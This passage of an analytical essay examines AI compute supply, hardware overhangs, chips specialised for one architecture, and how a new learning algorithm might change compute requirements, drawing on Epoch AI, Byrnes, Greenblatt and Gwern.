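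Small groups, by contrast, spend too little on experiments to justify much work on kernels, and they would receive little of the wider benefit. If a university team published the design and ten laboratories each saved $333 million, the laboratories would save $3.3 billion in total, while the team might get only citations. So the people who might find a new architecture can have much less reason to develop it than the field as a whole. Public funding or cheap AI-written kernels could narrow this gap.

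### Chips for one architecture or one model

Some companies have gone further and built chips that can run little besides Transformers. The American company Etched announced such a chip, Sohu, in 2024. It claimed a server with eight of them could produce more than 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B, a Transformer from Meta. Removing circuits that other programs need left room for more matrix arithmetic circuits. Etched said Sohu could not run recurrent networks. If it also could not run linear recurrent layers, it could not run hybrids that use them, such as Kimi K3.

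Taalas, a Canadian company, builds the parameters of one model into the chip itself, which removes most of the memory traffic that slows down text generation. In early 2026, it presented a chip for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and claimed about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. The chip can't switch to a different model, so the company's plan depends on producing new chips quickly. It says it can turn a finished model into hardware in about two months. The speed figure comes from Taalas itself and applies to running the model, not training it.

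Whether such chips make sense depends on how long their model or architecture will remain useful. Hooker writes that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. These figures date from 2019, and advanced chips probably cost more now. A Transformer-only chip that takes three years to develop makes sense only if developers will still be using Transformers for several years after that. A chip for a single model can pay off sooner if one customer needs that model in very large quantities, for example in a product that rarely changes.

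Patel points out that chips from Cerebras and Groq, which keep data in fast on-chip memory, also have difficulty with very large models and long texts. He doubts that a model with more than 10 trillion parameters and a million tokens of text would fit on Cerebras's hardware.

He also worries more broadly that a chip specialised for today's models can be wrong for the next ones. He expects Nvidia's GPUs to stay more general than competing chips because Nvidia has many customers who want different things. He also says Google is developing three TPU designs and renting GPUs from xAI at $11 an hour per chip. Google may need more computing capacity than it can build, but having several kinds of chip would also protect it if its preferred architecture changed.

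## How much spare computing capacity is left

Like Google, other companies are short of computing capacity. In April, Albergotti reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) that several leading AI laboratories feared they had bought too little. Yet the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Both can be true because a chip in use today may still be available to someone with a better use for it.

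### Where the idea of an overhang came from

In 2010, many people who expected human-level AI within decades based that forecast on the falling price of computers. They thought cheap, powerful hardware would arrive first and researchers would then work out the software. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the software took much longer. Sandberg summarised their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

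If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI on roughly the largest computer they can afford. They will have little capacity left to run extra copies, so further progress can be no faster than hardware improvement. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will have kept improving long after it became good enough. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives 20 years late, the money that would once have paid for one copy of the AI will pay for 1,024. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive fairly gradually if the software came early and suddenly if it came late.

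Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists spare hardware among the reasons an AI might improve very quickly after reaching human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, explains that Bostrom calculates a system's rate of progress by dividing the effort going into it by the difficulty of improving it. The difficulty could stay low because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, on a later chapter, adds that faster hardware progress would mean more spare hardware (a larger "overhang") and a faster rise in intelligence.

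Participants in the reading group weren't convinced. They asked why developers would wait until their AI reached human level before buying plenty of hardware, if hardware was cheap and useful. One reply was that the right algorithm might not work until its last piece was in place, so nobody would have a reason to buy hardware for it earlier. AI has since developed mostly as the sceptics expected. Developers found that larger training runs gave better models, and bought more chips at each step.

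The computing for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost very roughly $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and a similar amount on buildings and equipment. After its release, some observers expected projects 100 times as large within months, but nine months later no company had announced one. The companies could have paid for one, but their managers weren't yet persuaded that it was worth the money.

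These arguments treat three different things as spare capacity. The first is any chips that are idle or doing other work, which their owners can reassign. The second is any money that companies haven't spent on chips, though someone would still have to make and install the chips. The third is the computation that a better algorithm might save on every chip that already runs AI. A company could have used up one of these and still have plenty of another.

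### Whether other technologies had overhangs

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for historical cases of overhang to help judge whether a temporary ban on AI progress would lead to a burst of catching up afterwards, as developers used several years of hardware improvements at once. If technologies often behave this way, a pause could be riskier than steady progress, because society would have little time to adjust.

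The search covered two datasets, one with 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies and one with 21 detailed case studies, which together supplied several hundred graphs. To count as an overhang, a technology had to show a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then fast growth because its main input had improved during the pause.

The researcher found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. Few people spent serious money on the record, so nobody hurried to put a jet engine in a car. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose rapidly for two years, but they didn't quite return to the pre-war trend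 before progress paused again.

In a LessWrong discussion of the study *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a reader suggested warships as a counterexample. A treaty limited battleship construction between the world wars while engineers kept improving aircraft, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly in the 1940s. The researcher checked the figures and found a possible overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for other great powers. He also learned that the data contained errors of up to a factor of ten. War is the simpler explanation, since a country at war with Japan would have built many ships even without an earlier treaty.

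The study is weaker evidence about a new AI architecture than about a pause, because the researcher excluded cases in which a technical obstacle caused the delay. In one such case, the capacity of optical cables levelled off until engineers made three changes at once, and then it rose quickly back to the old trend. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow growth under an old design and fast growth under a new one. A better architecture would resemble these cases more than the end of a ban.

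A reader of the study raised a different objection on AI Impacts' blog. Most technologies advance through research on them, so progress stops when the research stops. But the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if no one trained leading models.

That was a stronger argument when video games paid for most GPUs. AI is now one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, as AI Impacts points out, so a long pause in AI would reduce the money available for better chips. Whether a pause builds up an overhang therefore depends mainly on chip production. If governments stopped all large training runs for two years while the stock of AI chips kept tripling every year, developers would return to nine times as much hardware. They would return to only 1.7 times as much if the stock grew by 30 per cent a year.

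The supply of chips would probably still grow somewhat during a pause that covers only training, because companies could earn money by running finished models. But customers would be using many of the new chips, and developers would have to take them back before starting larger training runs. AI Impacts adds that governments rarely lift a temporary ban completely, and that investors and skilled workers may have left the field by the time they do.

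### Who uses the chips that exist

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the same total peak throughput as about 20 million Nvidia H100s, or 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were in operation if buyers take three months to install a chip, and about 12 million if they take six.

The 4 to 8 million chips in between are the closest to idle hardware in these figures, but they were idle only because their owners hadn't finished installing them. If the total kept growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, it would have reached roughly 40 to 46 million by the end of September 2026.

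Epoch AI also estimates how much of this compute each leading developer used, and warns that these figures are more tentative than its usual work. The shares below assume 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| User, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | 6% or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 | 4% |
| The AI laboratories within Google and Meta | about 2.4 | 15% |
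| Everyone else | up to about 10 | up to 64% |

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. The estimate for Google and Meta is much rougher. They own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they also use it to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and Google rents much of its share to other businesses. Epoch AI guesses that their AI laboratories get about half of the companies' compute.

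"Everyone else" includes smaller developers of language models, companies that run open models, and people working on images, biology and robotics. Many of these users also run Transformers. For example, the software that ranks posts on Instagram is a large Transformer.

If OpenAI took over every other AI chip in the world, its compute would grow by a factor of 7 to 10. The five developers together used at least a third of the total, so taking over the rest would at most triple their compute, and it would leave none for the advertisers, scientists and smaller companies.

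### From slack to shortage

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) offers an explanation for how AI computing grew so quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games. They could adapt the designs to language models and shift factory capacity from other kinds of chip. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers, so the models had material to learn from and tasks to do.

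The essay says AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022. This is hard to reconcile with its other figure, a doubling every seven months, which would give a factor of about 170 over the 52 months from January 2022 to May 2026. Tripling every year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, would give about 120. Growth may have been faster at first, when sales of AI chips jumped in 2023, but a factor of 1,000 would require a doubling about every five months for more than four years. A factor somewhat above 100 has better support.

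The essay's main argument doesn't depend on the larger number. Its author thinks that manufacturers have already used much of the slack, and memory chips are the clearest example. According to one forecast he cites, AI will take more than half of the world's DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. At 69 per cent, taking all the remaining memory would increase AI's supply by only 45 per cent and leave none for laptops or phones. After that, AI can get more memory only if factories produce more.

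Prices also suggest that little working hardware is idle. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, and H100 rents had been falling for years, but they rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 per cent across the industry.

### Why growth falls to the rate of building

A working AI chip needs memory, electricity and a building with cooling, and the scarcest of these limits how many chips a company can run. If a company has ordered a million chips but has enough memory for 800,000 and enough electricity for 500,000, it can run only 500,000, and buying more chips won't help. With more electricity it could run up to 800,000, and then memory would be the limit.

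While there is spare capacity somewhere in the supply chain, a buyer with money can increase its compute much faster than the industry can by renting existing chips, outbidding other customers or paying a factory to switch products. Once those options run out, extra money mostly raises prices in the short term. Compute then grows only as fast as people can build new capacity, and larger projects take longer.

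Epoch AI estimated the delays in an earlier analysis, which used spending figures up to mid-2025:

| What a developer needs to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
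| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Build times vary widely between projects. xAI built Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Meta expected its much larger Hyperion site to take four to five years. Companies can overlap some of the work, for example by opening a site one building at a time.

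Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. This delay matters more because investors rarely commit to a thousandfold expansion all at once. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Investors prefer to fund one step and see whether it pays before deciding on the next, so if each step takes longer to build, they also wait longer to learn whether it worked.

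OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and Epoch AI assumed that this stock was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion in about 2030, but longer lead times moved the date to about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move it only to about 2032, and the rest of the postponement comes from compounding the delays. The result is sensitive to the assumed delay, and Epoch AI considered it plausible that the true delay was only four months per tenfold increase.

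Figures from 2026 show no slowdown so far. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and outside forecasts for its data centres predicted a similar increase in 2026. OpenAI's own plans imply slightly slower growth later. It plans to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of electrical capacity in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, compared with about threefold a year in the two years before.

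This is a weak test of the argument, though. Work on many of the data centres that opened in 2026 began at least a year earlier, and a factory ordered in 2026 won't supply chips until about 2030. OpenAI has also grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, which hides any limit on the total.

Epoch AI uses a simple calculation to show how long leading AI companies can keep increasing their compute faster than the world total grows. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five.

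The total may not keep tripling. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If both trends continue, each year's purchases would add about 2.2 times as much compute as the previous year's (1.7 × 1.3). The total can grow faster than that for a few years while it is still small compared with new purchases, but its growth would gradually slow towards 2.2 times a year.

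For the world's stock of computing capacity to keep quadrupling every year, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 3.1 a year. Epoch AI suggests that AI capital spending could reach $1 trillion in 2027. At that growth rate, it would then reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9 per cent of the world's current economic output. In 2020, large companies could have paid for a training run hundreds of times as expensive as GPT-3's out of their ordinary budgets. Another hundredfold increase in total spending would now cost about as much as the world produces in a year.

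### How busy chips can still be spare

Much of the third reserve, the possible savings from better algorithms, remains available despite the shortage. A company with a better algorithm can run it on the chips it already has and can also afford to pay more for other people's chips.

Suppose an advertising company rents a chip for $3 an hour and earns $4 from each hour of use. An AI developer earns $4.50 an hour from the same kind of chip. If a new algorithm triples the developer's hourly output, each hour becomes worth $13.50 at current prices. The developer can then offer $5 an hour, which is more than the advertiser earns, and take over the chip without a new one having to be built.

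The price of the developer's output would probably fall as more of it reached the market. If the price fell by half, an hour would be worth $6.75 and the developer could still outbid the advertiser by a wide margin. If it fell by two thirds, the developer could pay no more than before, so fewer chips would change hands, though its existing chips would still produce three times as much.

Companies already move busy or poorly used hardware to more valuable work. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free computing capacity for other products, according to Albergotti. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes the deal to xAI's inability to use the site well. The deal increased Anthropic's compute by up to about 30 per cent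 from the roughly one million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025.

Some chips are harder to reassign. Some owners have signed leases lasting several years, and others, such as Google and Meta, need the hardware for their own products. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so small groups of chips in scattered data centres are more useful for answering users' questions than for training a new model.

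## What a new architecture would do to compute requirements

A better algorithm can use the chips that companies already own only if it runs reasonably fast on them. The chip-time a new architecture saves therefore depends on its net gain, g × r, where g is its gain per FLOP and r is its relative utilisation.

### Three cases on the same 100,000 chips

Suppose a laboratory trains a Transformer for 100 days on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The run takes 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A new architecture with g = 10 would need 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its training time depends heavily on r. The values of g and r below are illustrative.

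| Case | r | Net gain (g × r) | Time to match the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs well on existing chips | 0.9 | 9 | 11 days |
| Runs badly until engineers write kernels | 0.05 | 0.5 | 200 days |
| The same design with good kernels | 0.6 | 6 | 17 days |
| Needs different chips but runs on H100s | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 days |

If the design runs well from the start, the laboratory can match its old model in 11 days, or train for the full 100 days and get a model that would have taken 900 days to train as a Transformer. The closest measured example is Olmo Hybrid, with r near 1 and a net gain of 1.5 to 2, so a gain of 9 would be far larger than any gain measured in hybrids.

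A design that lacks good kernels looks like a failure at first, because it takes twice as long as the Transformer. Adding them then raises its effective compute twelvefold on the same chips. A gain of this size is plausible, since Mamba's first custom kernel ran 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard PyTorch scan.

Kernels can't make a design run fast if its arithmetic intensity is too low. At an r of 0.01, the H100 runs at 0.4 per cent of its peak, the most it can reach on a calculation with about 1.2 FLOP per byte. To reach an r of 0.6, or 24 per cent of peak, the design has to perform at least 71 FLOP per byte. Engineers can therefore often estimate whether kernels will be enough before they write any. The estimate can be too pessimistic, because someone may rearrange the calculation, as the designers of Mamba-2 did.

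If no rearrangement works, the laboratory needs new chips, but perhaps not very many. Suppose each new chip has the H100's peak speed and runs the design at 40 per cent utilisation. Matching the 100,000 H100s running a Transformer would then take 10,000 new chips if g = 10, or 1,000 if g = 100. A very large gain would therefore make the shortage of suitable chips much less important.

### Byrnes's case for a very large gain

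Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects such a gain. In 2025, he argued that language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can invent new science and carry out large projects without human help. He thinks AGI will come from a different kind of learning algorithm that works more like the human brain.

The brain is also Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. That design has barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet people have used it to develop farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found. He also notes that LSTMs and Transformers follow different scaling curves, so the curves for today's models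 may be a poor guide to how the next kind will scale.

He guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At 40 per cent utilisation, ten H100s would need 58 days for 2 × 10²² FLOP, so his two estimates differ by a factor of about four, which is acceptable for a guess of this kind.

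In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes treats the brain's own computation as an upper limit on the compute needed to run an AGI. Joe Carlsmith estimated in a report on the subject that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that reproducing each one takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Byrnes argues for at most 10¹⁴ signals per second and about one FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s he gives for the RTX 4090, a gaming GPU from 2022.

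He thinks the real requirement could be perhaps 100 times lower, because programmers could implement the brain's algorithm directly without simulating neurons. He compares this to imitating a 1990 games console that had a 3-megahertz processor. A nearly perfect imitation needed a 3-gigahertz computer, but rougher versions ran most games on 25-megahertz machines. He also estimates that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB, which is about half the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090 graphics card. In early 2023, he gave a 75 per cent chance that one such card would be enough to run a human-level AGI.

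At the time, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for running human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit. Byrnes suspects many of them expected a scaled-up version of existing methods.

By the same reasoning, twenty years of brain activity at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s gives a rough training figure of 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/300 of what GPT-4 used. At the top of both of Carlsmith's ranges, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times what GPT-4 used. These estimates are therefore compatible with a very large saving in training compute or with none. They leave out whatever evolution contributed before birth, which Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could replace by trial and error.

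Even the higher figure would take the laboratory's 100,000 H100s only about 18 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If someone found the algorithm and it ran well on GPUs, existing hardware would be enough at either end of the range.

### Whether GPUs would still be useful

The brain's operations may be a poor fit for GPUs. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the RTX 4090 reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication, while the brain's activity is very sparse, with most synapses carrying no signal at any moment.

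The roofline model gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. The RTX 4090 reads about one trillion bytes a second from memory. If each signal required the card to fetch a separate 16-bit weight, it could process about 5 × 10¹¹ signals a second, or one two-hundredth of the 10¹⁴ in Byrnes's estimate. Matching the brain would then take about 200 cards. That would undermine the claim about a single gaming PC, but it is still far fewer cards than a large data centre holds.

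Byrnes thinks GPUs wouldn't be the best possible chips for the new algorithm but would run it well enough after some software development. He expects researchers to do that development early, while the new approach still seems unimportant. He notes that people already use GPUs for many AI algorithms that aren't neural networks.

Another participant in the discussion agreed that researchers could probably translate any such architecture into a form that runs efficiently on GPUs or TPUs, but thought this might take years if the original form was very inefficient. In that case, r would stay low until someone wrote the right kernels. The two views differ mainly on whether researchers would do that work before the new approach had shown convincing results.

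### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that the first working version of a new approach would need so little compute, because developers usually get a poor version of a technology before a good one. He expects someone to make the approach useful on a very large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers might also combine it with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

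In his scenario, the early version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and researchers would then spend a long time closing that gap. Using Byrnes's upper limit for the brain, a thousand lifetimes is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which existing data centres could supply in weeks. Existing hardware would therefore still speed up the change, as Greenblatt acknowledges. But once a developer had used all the available chips, further growth would depend on how fast companies could build more.

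Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. He gives a 10 per cent chance of a smaller surprise, in which a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, comes before AI can fully automate AI research. He calls these views provisional.

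Byrnes and Greenblatt both use Go as an analogy. Byrnes argues that a program that learns from scratch takes a long time to reach human level but little more to pass it. As Greenblatt reads the record, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, so its total compute grew less than threefold. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers choose a model suited to each amount of compute.

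The disagreement depends on whether weak versions of the new algorithm would be useful. Byrnes thinks language models could already do everything these versions could do, and do it better, so nobody would build large clusters for them. He also thinks that adding imitation of human text would hold the algorithm back. Greenblatt thinks imitation would make early versions useful sooner. The history of hybrid models supports Greenblatt's view, because developers combined recurrence with attention long before a purely recurrent model could replace the Transformer. But those hybrids changed only one component, while Byrnes is predicting a different way of learning.

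In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes acknowledged that the abilities of language models would have surprised him if he had made firm predictions. He still expected that they wouldn't be able to invent whole new fields over long periods. He compared language models to aeroplanes and the new approach to rockets, since a better part for a rocket engine doesn't make aeroplanes fly any better. If he is right, researchers could make important progress on the new algorithm without improving any Transformer, and tests of language models wouldn't show it. He declined to describe the algorithm in detail because he thinks the world isn't ready for it, so outsiders can't measure its g or r.

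### Training that a large cluster cannot share

In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern worried about a discovery that would make most of a large GPU cluster useless for training. Today, developers split a big batch of text among many chips, average the corrections each chip computes, and update the model once. A typical run needs hundreds of thousands of these updates. Gwern asks what would happen if the best method instead needed millions or billions of small updates, each depending on the one before.

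He lists several discoveries that could have this effect:

- An optimiser that uses more information about how the error changes with the parameters. It might learn so much from each example that it would be the best choice even if it were hard to spread over many chips.
- A recurrent architecture that can't train on all positions at once, so that chips constantly have to exchange intermediate results.
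- A training method that works best with very small batches, perhaps a single example, and a very long run.
- A way of finding or creating the most useful next example. If each example depends on what the model has just learned, preparing a large batch in advance gains little.

ParaRNN describes a way to train recurrent networks in parallel, which makes the recurrent version somewhat less likely. The other three versions don't depend on the architecture, so a Transformer could also become hard to train in parallel.

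Gwern estimates that a method like this might keep a few dozen GPUs busy, perhaps a hundred. Adding more would slow the run, because the chips would spend longer waiting for each other. In a cluster of a million GPUs, the rest could only run older models or do other low-value work. A shift towards search, in which a model explores many possible solutions and learns from the best, would reduce the cluster's value much less, because separate machines can explore separate branches.

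The best hardware for such training would be a single very fast chip. Suppose it completes an update in 1 millisecond and a GPU takes 50 milliseconds. In half a year, the fast chip would make about 16 billion updates. The GPU would need 25 years for the same sequence, and buying more GPUs wouldn't help. Gwern concludes that the company with the fast chips could be years ahead of everyone else.

He gives this scenario a probability below 25 per cent, which he thinks is high enough for a company spending over $100 billion to put at least $100 million into insurance. For example, the company could buy the right to purchase future chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. If the scenario would otherwise make $50 billion of GPUs worthless and the insurance prevented that loss, $100 million would be worth paying at any probability above 0.2 per cent.

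### Testing the 25 years

The factor of 50 is an assumption, and the evidence Gwern cites for it is indirect. Cerebras's first machine solved a set of linear equations in 28 microseconds per round, compared with about 2,000 microseconds on a cluster of ordinary processors. Gwern describes this as more than 200 times as fast, but 2,000 / 28 is about 71, and the comparison doesn't involve GPUs. His other figure, a 20-fold advantage over H100s, is for generating text with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If training had the same advantage, the 25 years would become 10.

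A competitor could also split each update among several GPUs. CNews' *Создатель «самого большого в мире процессора» отказался от IPO* (2025) gives a peak of 125,000 trillion FLOP/s for Cerebras's third wafer-sized chip, the WSE-3. That equals the peak of 50 Blackwell GPUs at 2,500 trillion each. If the GPUs lost half their time waiting for each other, the wafer would be only twice as fast, and the competitor would need one year. The wafer's peak may depend on skipping zeros, as some of Nvidia's advertised figures do. A 50-fold speed gap is plausible only if each update is so small that the GPUs spend most of their time exchanging data.

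Memory limits the wafer too. The WSE-3 has 44 GB on the chip. Standard training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, so the chip can hold about 2.7 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. A larger model would have to be spread over several wafers or repeatedly fetch data from off the chip, and either would slow every update.

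The new method would also have to learn far more per FLOP than a Transformer does. If it can use only 100 GPUs out of a million, then r, the share of the cluster it can use, is 0.0001, and g, its gain per FLOP, has to exceed 10,000 before it beats a Transformer trained on the whole cluster for the same time. That may be possible, since Byrnes expects a gain of about this kind. But a method that was only ten or a hundred times as good per FLOP would lose to the Transformer on the large cluster.

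A company that trained the new model on a few fast chips could still use its old GPU cluster to run the model for millions of users, as long as it ran well on GPUs.

### Cerebras and Groq in late 2026

Gwern ruled out Groq as insurance because its chips don't train models. Nvidia has since paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology. Groq's chips keep all their data in on-chip memory and can read it at 150 TB/s, about 19 times as fast as a Blackwell GPU reads its main memory. But Groq's first chip held only about 230 MB, so a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters would need about 60 of them.

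Cerebras has also grown mainly by running trained models, since generating text is already a serial task. In August 2025, it claimed a speed of 3,000 tokens a second for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. That speed doesn't directly measure how fast the hardware trains models. The model's weights take up about 60 GB, so even this fairly small model doesn't fit on one WSE-3 chip.

In 2024, Gwern put Cerebras's latest valuation at about $4 billion. In October 2025, the company withdrew its first plan to go public, and it listed in May 2026. By November 2026, it had $26.1 billion of contracted work, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). Much of this depends on a $20 billion agreement to provide computing power for OpenAI (CNA, *Cerebras lifts annual sales forecast on strong AI-linked demand, shares surge*, 2026). Cerebras has also signed Microsoft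 as a customer. It uses AMD's GPUs to process prompts before its own chips generate the answers.

The stock of wafer-sized chips remains small. Cerebras expects revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2025. But customers who want fast text generation are paying for more of these chips, so a company that discovered a serial training method a few years from now would find a larger supply than Gwern did in 2024, though it would have to outbid OpenAI and other customers for the chips.

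### What survives a change of chip

A company that had to replace its chips could keep its buildings, power supply and much of its cooling, which are among the slowest parts to replace. Gwern's rough budget for a large site is at least $50 billion for GPUs and another $50 billion for everything around them. On that split, the company could lose half its investment.

Cerebras expected its manufacturing capacity to increase more than tenfold during 2026, but a shortage of data centre space still limited its cloud business, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026). *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*, a German report on the same results, adds that the company was behind schedule on its OpenAI contract because the data centres weren't ready. A firm that already had powered buildings full of obsolete GPUs could replace the machines and avoid that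 wait.

Existing chip factories could be partly reused for a new architecture. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes wafers for both Nvidia and Cerebras, but it had to develop a special process to connect the sections of a Cerebras wafer into one chip. Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of the processor in Nvidia's H100, and holds 44 GB of data. The H100 has 80 GB in separate memory chips beside its processor. If a new architecture needed all its data on the processor, memory factories couldn't help much, and demand would shift to the factories that make processors.

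If a new architecture required different chips, a company's existing kernels and compilers would lose most of their value, as would much of its engineers' detailed knowledge of GPUs. The company would also need different memory and network equipment if the new chips moved data differently.

### How long a new chip takes

Chips usually take two to three years to develop, although Google's first TPU took only 15 months. Cerebras started in 2015 and presented its first chip in 2019. It needed longer because hardly anything about a wafer-sized processor was standard.

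Engineers don't have to solve every problem again for later generations of a chip, but each generation still takes time. Cerebras released the WSE-2 in April 2021 and the WSE-3 nearly three years later, in March 2024. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026), Cerebras's fifth-generation chip was in system testing in November 2026, with release planned for summer 2027. Even with working chips, engineers may need more than half a year before customers can buy a system.

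AI could shorten the design stage. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2026 that an AI tool now adapts the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process overnight on one GPU, work that used to take eight people about ten months. That is one well-defined task, but Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to cut the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks. Factories would still have to make the chips, and engineers would have to test them and install them in data centres.

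### Neuromorphic and analog chips

If the next architecture resembles the brain, the best hardware for it might too. Neuromorphic chips place memory next to many small processors, which work only when a signal arrives. Analog chips store weights as physical properties of their components, such as electrical resistance, and multiply by passing currents through those components. Both designs reduce the movement of data, which uses a lot of energy in GPUs. Some supporters of these chips think only they can keep improving once ordinary chips stop becoming more energy-efficient.

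Measured results so far come from small models. In 2023, IBM researchers ran a speech recognition network with about 45 million weights on five analog chips, with nearly the same accuracy as in software. In 2025, researchers tested a language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chip. They chose an architecture without ordinary matrix multiplication to suit the chip, and reported preliminary results of up to three times the throughput of a Transformer on a small GPU, with half the energy.

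Both groups used the chips to run finished models, not to train large ones. Kimi K3 has about 7,600 times as many parameters as the model on Loihi 2. An architecture that needed neuromorphic or analog hardware would therefore start with almost no usable chips and many scaling problems still to solve.

### Why total FLOP/s can mislead

Forecasters often add up the peak FLOP/s of all AI chips. This works reasonably well while most chips are similar and run similar models. Once chips differ, utilisation has to go inside the sum:

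**effective compute = time × Σ (number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × g)**

The sum has one term for each type of chip, based on the architecture its owner runs on it. Suppose two companies each have one million H100-equivalents. The first has only GPUs, while the second has 900,000 GPUs and 100,000 new chips suited to an architecture with g = 10 and r = 0.01 on GPUs. The first company should keep using Transformers. The second gets as much from its new chips as the first gets from its whole stock, and it can still run Transformers on its GPUs. The two companies have the same total FLOP/s, but the second has 1.9 times as much effective compute if it can make good use of both kinds of model.

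Memory bandwidth can mislead in the same way. Analysts usually count the bandwidth of the separate memory chips beside a processor. Groq's processors have no separate memory chips, so their bandwidth would count as zero even though they read data much faster than a GPU. American export rules also classify chips by peak operations and the bandwidth of separate memory, so they could underrate a chip with a different design.

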